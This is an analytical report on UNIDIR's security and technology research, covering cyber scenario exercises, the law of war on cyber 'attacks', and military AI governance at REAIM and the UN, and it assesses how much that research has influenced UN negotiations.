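Inside the perimeter, the malware altered the chemical dosing at Ursa's water plants and made the chlorine levels in drinking water unsafe. Untreated waste flowed into a lake shared by three States. The power grid had no fail-safes, and blackouts spread to Malin. UNIDIR added a fourth stage, "beyond the perimeter", to cover the law and diplomacy that the framework omits. A security firm linked the malware to a group connected to another State, Cosmos. Ursa and its partners traced the operation to Cosmos's territory, and Ursa called a regional meeting to discuss a collective response.

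UNIDIR showed a video of each stage, and a panel of officials, company staff and other experts then discussed what the defenders could have done. Speakers wanted legal protection for researchers who report flaws in good faith, and recommended dividing networks into small segments to slow intruders. Microsoft, a donor to the programme and a large cloud provider, had a speaker on the first panel. The second panel nevertheless gave cloud providers the main responsibility for securing their networks and supply chains.

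The participants watched and discussed a fixed story that they could not change, so UNIDIR's later description of this as a "hands-on, real-world approach" overstates it. The main lesson, that earlier disclosure of the flaw might have prevented the disaster, was already in the script. Rafiq prints that lesson word for word under both of the first two panels, so the panel on perimeter defence has none of its own. The scenario was a good way to explain a complicated incident to diplomats, but it produced less evidence than the table-top exercises on autonomous weapons, which at least collected experts' choices.

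### "Attack" and "data" in the law of war

The rules that protect civilians in war apply mainly to "attacks", which a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Most cyber operations cause no physical damage, so how a State interprets "attack" largely determines which rules bind its cyber forces.

In 2026, Giacomo Biggio, a law lecturer at the University of Bristol, and Kastelic published *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, which compares States' published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace. By the end of 2025, 36 States had published a position, and 32 of them covered the law of war. The paper sorts their views on two questions.

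| Question | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Undecided or unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is an attack? | Only an operation expected to cause death, injury or physical damage: 6 States | Also an operation that stops a system from working: 12 States | 6 States |
| Is data an "object" that the law can protect? | No: 2 States | Yes: 7 States | 2 States |

Israel takes a narrow view of what counts as an attack, under which cutting the power to a military airfield would qualify if the attacker expected an aircraft to crash as a result. Japan and Costa Rica take a broader view. Japan gives the example of an operation that stops medical institutions from functioning, and Costa Rica would include some ransomware.

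Biggio and Kastelic tested the readings on a hypothetical case. An army sends a wiper, malware that destroys data, into the control system of a power grid that supplies two data centres. One runs military simulations and the other stores civilian social security records.

In the first version, the army expects the operation to start fires in both buildings, so it is an attack on either reading. The commander must then weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage. That harm includes the damaged buildings and servers, but it includes the lost records only on the broad reading of data.

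In the second version, the army expects to delete data without causing physical damage. On the broad reading this is still an attack, and a wiper that spreads uncontrollably between military and civilian data would be unlawful. On the narrow reading it is not an attack, so the commander need not weigh the lost records against the military gain. Beyond respecting any special protections, the commander has only a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians.

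The broad reading, which counts data as a target, can also make cyber operations more attractive. An attacker who can gain a similar advantage from several targets must pick the one that endangers civilians least, and so may have to delete data instead of destroying the building that holds it.

Biggio and Kastelic first explain that armed forces may direct operations only at military objectives, even when those operations fall short of an attack. This is inconsistent with their conclusion in the second version that the rules on distinguishing military from civilian targets would not limit the army. If their first statement is right, deliberately targeting the civilian data centre could be unlawful on either reading, and the two sides would disagree less than the case suggests.

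Twelve States take the broad view of an attack, twice as many as take the narrow one, but they make up only about 6% of the UN's members. Biggio and Kastelic also had to interpret vague wording to classify some States. The counts are most useful for showing which States have committed themselves to a position. Biggio and Kastelic recommend that more governments publish their positions and discuss worked cases like theirs.

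### Subsea cables and cyber threats

UNIDIR and Norway hosted a session on protecting subsea cables in June 2025. The cables carry over 99% of data traffic between continents, according to Digital Watch's summary of the session, *Protection of Subsea Communication Cables* (2025). Ministers at the session cited recent damage in the Baltic Sea as evidence that the cables are vulnerable to both accidents and sabotage.

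In its first study of cables, UNIDIR (2023) accepted that governments had legitimate security concerns but questioned their responses. It urged them to cooperate on making the global system more resilient, to treat cables as critical infrastructure and to work more closely with the companies involved.

*Achieving Depth* (Kavanagh, Franken and He, 2025) then examined what it means in practice for a government to call cables critical infrastructure. It drew on research about other critical infrastructure, which divides resilience into the capacity to absorb damage, restore service and adapt afterwards. Cable companies generally design their systems with all three in mind, and the paper concluded that effective government action can strengthen these capacities. The label probably changes little unless the government also takes practical steps, such as speeding up permits for repair ships.

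*Securing Cyberspace for Peace*, the programme's review of cyber threats in 2025, is a broad introduction to the threats, the groups behind them, and the effects of AI and quantum computing. One of its main themes is that the distinction between States and other actors, such as criminals and activists, is becoming less clear, which complicates any response. The review relies on public reporting, expert views and a conference held in 2024. It therefore misses incidents that victims kept secret, and is more useful for briefing new diplomats than for measuring whether attacks are increasing.

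The programme also publishes studies of individual countries' cyber forces. In a March 2026 UNIDIR paper, So Jeong Kim compared South Korea's official strategies and found a shift from defence in 2019 towards offensive power in 2024. South Korea is a UNIDIR donor, so the institute does publish on its donors' offensive capabilities. The paper draws on official documents, laws and the structure of agencies, which are better evidence of a country's doctrine than of what its forces can do.

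### The Cyber Policy Portal

The Cyber Policy Portal is a free website with a profile of each UN member State. Each profile lists the State's cyber strategies and laws, the agencies in charge, its national incident response team and its international agreements. The portal also has a database of policy documents and, according to Biggio and Kastelic, holds every public national position on international law in cyberspace.

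A delegate preparing for a debate on the law of war could look up which governments have defined "attack", read their exact words and find possible allies. A foreign ministry drafting its own position could do the same, since States usually study existing positions first.

UNIDIR counted more than 60,000 views from more than 55,000 users in 2025 for the Cyber Policy Portal and its AI counterpart combined. That is about one view per user, so most visitors probably looked something up once and did not return. UNIDIR does not break these figures down by portal or distinguish diplomats from students and journalists. The figures therefore do not show whether the portals have a few hundred regular users in foreign ministries, which would matter more to the programme's purpose than the total.

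### The Watchtower and other technologies

The Security and Technology Programme shares the Science and Technology Watchtower, an EU-funded project, with other UNIDIR programmes. The project runs from 2025 to 2028 and covers conventional arms, weapons of mass destruction and ICT. The rest of the research in this section is mainly the programme's own.

Staff scan continuously for new technologies, and networks of outside scientists and disarmament specialists help them identify risks and judge their importance. UNIDIR is setting up three networks, one each for conventional arms, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons. ICT is one of the project's three subjects but has no network of its own, perhaps because the programme already has a large cyber team. UNIDIR's description of the project gives no criteria for choosing one technology over another, so outsiders cannot easily tell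 what the staff considered and rejected.

In May 2026 the Watchtower published a primer on additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, by Sarah Grand-Clément and Sunniva Selmer Reinertsen. They explain how the technology works, which military equipment it can help make, who wants it and what its limits are. They also examine the risk that weapons will spread or reach unauthorised users, and look for gaps in existing arms controls. 3D printing is not new, as they acknowledge, but better machines and lower costs have brought it into military supply chains. The choice of topic suggests that the Watchtower tracks changes in how armed forces use a technology as well as new inventions.

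Quantum computing is a smaller part of UNIDIR's research. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects communications today. UNIDIR expanded its work on the technology in 2025, focusing on how it combines with AI, but the institute's annual report gives no findings.

The programme also holds the Innovations Dialogue, a conference that examines one new technology at a time. The 2025 dialogue covered neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or influence activity in the brain and nerves. According to UNIDIR's summary, military laboratories are studying whether these devices could sharpen soldiers' thinking and senses or let soldiers control uncrewed vehicles directly from the brain. Participants discussed the risks of the technology, which also has civilian uses, and possible rules for it. The November 2026 dialogue covered electromagnetic disruption,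 which includes jamming radio signals and damaging electronics with bursts of energy. UNIDIR published its report on the neurotechnology dialogue in April 2026, so a report on the 2026 dialogue will probably follow in 2027.

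## How the research reaches UN negotiations in Geneva and New York

UNIDIR has no vote at the UN, so its ideas can enter an agreed text only if a government or the chair of the talks takes them up. The programme has five main ways of making that more likely.

| Route | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A request from the General Assembly | A government to sponsor it, and enough votes | The request brings no money, or the resulting event leads to no decision |
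| Technical help to a chair | The chair's trust | The chair leaves, or States reject the chair's proposals |
| Briefings and side events | An invitation, or a room near the talks | Delegates already have instructions from their capitals |
| Regional consultations | Governments to host and pay for them | The hosts ignore the results, or major powers reject the forum |
| Training of diplomats | Donors, and ministries that release staff | The diplomats move to other posts |

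A General Assembly request gives UNIDIR the clearest mandate. One such request, in December 2018, led to the first Innovations Dialogue. But donors pay for the programme's staff, so they largely determine how much UNIDIR can do in response.

UNIDIR spent only about $17,000 in 2025 on its quarterly briefings to all the UN's regional groups. That year it also spoke at an Arria-formula meeting on how safe and trustworthy AI could help maintain peace. Members of the Security Council hold these meetings informally and take no decisions at them. UNIDIR counts this as a briefing of the Security Council and a sign of its growing influence, but the invitation shows only that some Council members valued its expertise.

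In 2025 UNIDIR trained more than 750 diplomats and policymakers in ICT security and international law in cyberspace, through 28 initiatives. It expanded this work in South-East Asia, the wider Asia-Pacific region, Latin America and Africa. The Women in AI Fellowship brings women diplomats to Geneva each year to study the technology, law and policy of AI. It drew more than 250 applications from 90 States in 2025, an increase of 150%.

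These figures show strong demand but don't measure whether the training changed what anyone did in a negotiation. For cyber law, UNIDIR could test this fairly easily by counting how many governments published a national position on the subject after their officials took the course. The test would be imperfect, because ministries already drafting a position are more likely to send people.

### Geneva and New York

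Most of the programme's staff, including the cyber team, work in Geneva, where the GGE on LAWS meets. The First Committee meets in New York, as does the Global Mechanism, the new permanent forum on ICT security and the cyber team's most important forum.

UNIDIR created a New York liaison officer post in 2021, but it has been vacant since mid-2023. For 2026, UNIDIR planned to cover the work with Persi Paoli, who was based in New York, and a temporary officer one grade below the vacant post. Persi Paoli has since left his post, which leaves the plan without a senior person unless Bosco also works from New York.

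The change came shortly before a busy autumn. UNIDIR updated its web page on First Committee side events on 9 October 2026, so it was still active around the committee. Researchers can meet delegates at side events while resolutions are under discussion. But delegates often need answers at short notice, and someone who lives in New York can give them more easily than a visitor. Where the next head will work is therefore relevant to a donor interested in the New York talks.

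### Cyber security: from a simulation to a permanent forum

When a cyber incident seems to involve another country, officials need to know whom to contact there. The 2021–2025 OEWG on ICT security set up a global directory of such contacts as a confidence-building measure. UNIDIR helped the group's chair design, organise and run the directory's first simulation exercise. More than 130 contacts from about 80 States, roughly two-fifths of the UN's members, took part. UNIDIR then held a follow-up event on how to get States more involved.

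This is the programme's clearest practical contribution to a UN process. The chair needed help with a task that States had already agreed on, and UNIDIR had the staff to do it. In its annual report, UNIDIR says only that the exercise gave "practical insight" into how the directory works. The evidence would be stronger if UNIDIR had also reported what went wrong, such as how many contacts failed to reply, and what States changed afterwards.

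The working group also discussed a report by UNIDIR and the Organization of American States on how to bring the UN's agenda on women, peace and security into the 11 voluntary cyber norms. The report draws on cases from Canada, Chile and Costa Rica. UNIDIR does not link it to any change in the norms.

The Global Mechanism, which replaced the working group, held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive plenary from 20 to 24 July, under Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador. Dominioni and Persi Paoli's history of the working group came out on 24 June, in time for new delegates to read it before the plenary. After the plenary, UNIDIR published a summary, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. UNIDIR prepared it with AI tools and staff checked it, but the institute warns that it may still contain errors. The summary is useful for small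 delegations that could not follow all nine meetings, but the linked transcripts are a safer source for quoting a State's position.

Much of the detailed work now moves to two thematic groups, which meet in December 2026. Australia and Egypt lead the group on emerging threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the group on the basic capacities States need to protect it. López has also set up a pool of experts and sent out guiding questions for the groups. UNIDIR (2026) opened a web page for its side events at the mechanism on 27 November.

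The groups suit the programme well because they are supposed to produce practical work on subjects it already studies. In July, delegates raised subsea cables, quantum computing, AI and the blurred line between States and criminals, all of which UNIDIR's publications discuss. This overlap is poor evidence of UNIDIR's influence, because governments had their own reasons to worry about cables after the damage in the Baltic, and about ransomware after the attacks in Ireland and Tonga.

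UNIDIR may have an advantage over other research institutes in the new forum because, as a UN body, it presumably doesn't need accreditation. Some States have objected to the accreditation of outside organisations, an issue that Canada, Norway, Italy and the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London all raised in July. UNIDIR still needs good relations with a new chair and four co-facilitators, which its work for the old chair doesn't guarantee.

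### Military AI: the consultations and the REAIM summit

The Netherlands and the Republic of Korea started the REAIM summits in 2023, outside the UN, to get governments, companies and researchers talking about military AI. UNIDIR says it has advised each host government. It also facilitated regional consultations before the second and third summits. Spain, the host of the third summit, joined the other two governments in convening the 2025 consultations.

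| Region | Place | Dates in 2025 | Host or co-host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | Seoul | 20–21 May | Republic of Korea |
| Europe and North America | Geneva and online | 5 June | France |
| West Asia and the Middle East | Islamabad | 17–18 June | Pakistan |
| Africa | Nairobi | 27–28 August | Kenya |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | New York and online | 8–9 December | Spain, Republic of Korea, Netherlands |

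Each meeting covered national policies, the earlier summits and hopes for the next one. UNIDIR also ran a table-top exercise, as the 2024 consultations had recommended. Participants chose what assurances they would want before buying three kinds of military AI: electronic warfare systems, swarms of uncrewed vehicles for surveillance, and decision-support systems.

The programme's researcher attended all five meetings and wrote them up in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026). The report found that governments wanted to move from principles to practical tools and to work more closely with industry. They disagreed less than in 2024 about the main concerns, although their technical capacity still differed widely. Many preferred to hold talks between States at the UN rather than in outside initiatives. Korea and Spain, two of the sponsors of REAIM, which is one such initiative,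 paid for the report.

The summit took place in A Coruña on 4–5 February 2026. Its outcome text, REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, has clear similarities to the consultations. It says it is time to put the earlier principles into practice, and it asks future hosts to strengthen links with industry. It also invites companies to address user interface problems, which had come up in UNIDIR's exercise.

However, the text names neither UNIDIR nor the consultations. It cites a report by the Secretary-General and another by the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body to which UNIDIR also contributed. The same ideas could have come from either report or from the governments themselves. UNIDIR launched Afina's report at the summit, probably too late to shape the text. Any influence more likely came earlier, through the meetings and UNIDIR's advice to the hosts.

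According to UNIDIR's Afina, Korea "crystallized" the views from the 2024 consultations in that year's summit document, the Blueprint for Action. This is plausible, since Korea was running the summit and had helped convene the consultations. Comparing drafts of the Blueprint from before and after the consultations would show how much the text changed.

Even if research had directly shaped the text of the 2026 REAIM summit document, its effect would have been limited. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit backed the document, and the United States and China did not, according to Digital Pakistan's *US and China Reject AI Warfare Rules at Summit*. The document drew less support than its two predecessors and left out three of the Global Commission's five core recommendations, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

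### Military AI: the move into the UN

A separate UN process began in December 2024, when the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to gather views on military AI and report on them. A second resolution, in December 2025, set up three days of informal exchanges about that report (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta 2026, *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism*). The exchanges took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026 and were the first such gathering under UN auspices (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs organised them.

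UNIDIR arranged its own events around this timetable. It held its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in March 2025, a few weeks before the deadline for submitting views to the Secretary-General, according to UNIDIR's *Benchmark I* (2026). More than 500 people attended in Geneva and another 6,000 followed online, UNIDIR's largest event audience up to then. People of 53 nationalities sent in more than 245 abstracts. UNIDIR says the conference helped participants refine their submissions, but gives no example of a submission that changed.

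The second conference, on 18–19 June 2026, began the day after the informal exchanges ended. UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on 17 June, after a briefing with Switzerland and Pakistan. Digital Watch announced the briefing in *UNIDIR launches platform for AI peace and security policy*. Diplomats in Geneva for the UN talks could therefore attend all three events in one week. UNIDIR (2026) described the second conference's programme but gave no attendance figure.

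Most States at the exchanges wanted a new UN process open to all members, and many suggested an open-ended working group (OEWG). Several wanted the process to focus on specific topics, such as confidence-building measures, according to Vestner and Cleobury's Just Security article *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). UNIDIR's road map had recommended both a UN process and work on such measures a year earlier.

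It is hard to say whether UNIDIR influenced the Netherlands and Korea or they influenced it. The two countries sponsored the UN resolution, organised the REAIM summits and gave money to UNIDIR. They hear its advice regularly, and it works on questions they have already chosen. The General Assembly had taken up the subject before the road map appeared. UNIDIR probably supplied arguments and detail for a policy that these governments already favoured.

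The big military powers are harder to persuade. The United States voted against the 2025 resolution and stayed away from the exchanges, arguing that a UN role in deciding AI's future violated national sovereignty. Russia also voted against but attended, and wanted any talks to proceed by consensus. China voted in favour and supported a new process. Vestner and Cleobury suggest that a consensus rule might bring in the United States and Russia, because each could then block any outcome it disliked.

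States had their first chance to create the new process at the First Committee in October 2026. Many wanted to know the future of the LAWS talks before committing themselves, but the decision on those talks was not due until November. The two authors, who work at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, see UNIDIR's Centre as a stable place for discussion before and after a new process begins, but not as a substitute for one. Kenya has announced a fourth REAIM summit for April 2027. UNIDIR is well placed to advise Kenya because the country hosted the African consultations in 2024 and 2025.

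### Autonomous weapons: research meets a veto

UNIDIR has long researched autonomous weapons, but its latest annual report mentions its support for the talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in only one clause and does not describe that support. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS met on 2–6 March and 31 August–4 September 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Between the two sessions, on 15 June, UNIDIR published a compendium of scenarios for analysing the legal, operational and technical aspects of these weapons.

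The main decision came in November, at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. The convention works by consensus, so any one country could block them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted binding rules.

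At about 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft still called on States to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By 3:30 a.m., the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that States agreed to elaborate a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half empty.

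Better research would probably not have changed that result. UNIDIR's studies help delegates work out which kinds of human control are feasible, but in November they were arguing about whether to start negotiating at all. Russia and the United States wanted to remain free to develop the weapons, and a compendium of scenarios gives them no reason to surrender that freedom.

The next two years may suit UNIDIR better, because delegates will have to discuss what an instrument should contain and could use the scenarios to test draft wording. If an article required a person to approve each target, for example, they could ask how it would apply to a weapon that had lost its radio link. If they revised the article as a result, UNIDIR could for the first time point to particular wording that its work had changed.

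### How strong the evidence of influence is

The strongest evidence of the research's effect would be a national policy or UN text that adopted and credited a UNIDIR proposal. Attendance and download figures are the weakest, because they measure only interest.

| Strength | Kind of evidence | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | A State or UN text adopts a proposal and credits UNIDIR | None of the three cases |
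| Fairly strong | A UN chair uses UNIDIR's help to carry out an agreed task | The simulation for the contacts directory |
| Moderate | Governments commission work, and their later text is similar | The REAIM consultations |
| Fairly weak | Officials invite UNIDIR to speak, or States come to favour something it had recommended | The Security Council meeting; the June 2026 exchanges |
| Weak | UNIDIR publishes, trains or holds events around a negotiation | The LAWS talks; the Global Conference; the fellowship and cyber training |

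The simulation ranks highest because UNIDIR carried out a specific task for a UN body. That work helped put an agreed measure into practice but did not change what States had agreed. The REAIM case could rank higher if Korea or Spain confirmed which passages came from the consultations.

Other parts of UNIDIR have firmer evidence of their influence. UNIDIR's annual report cites the exact paragraph in which the Secretary-General acknowledged the usefulness of its dashboard on arms flows, and says its research on small armed vessels without crews led to a proposal to widen the UN's register of conventional arms. The report gives no example as specific for the technology programme. One reason may be that military AI and cyber security have few binding agreements to amend, so there are fewer texts in which influence could appear.

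Most of the evidence for all three cases comes from UNIDIR itself. Its trustees praised the "timeliness, relevance and impact" of its research in June 2026, but they also approve its programme of work, so they are not outside evaluators. Vestner and Cleobury, writing independently, view the new Centre favourably, but they do not test whether UNIDIR's research has changed a negotiation. A funder could learn more by asking the former OEWG chair and the REAIM hosts what they would have done differently without UNIDIR.
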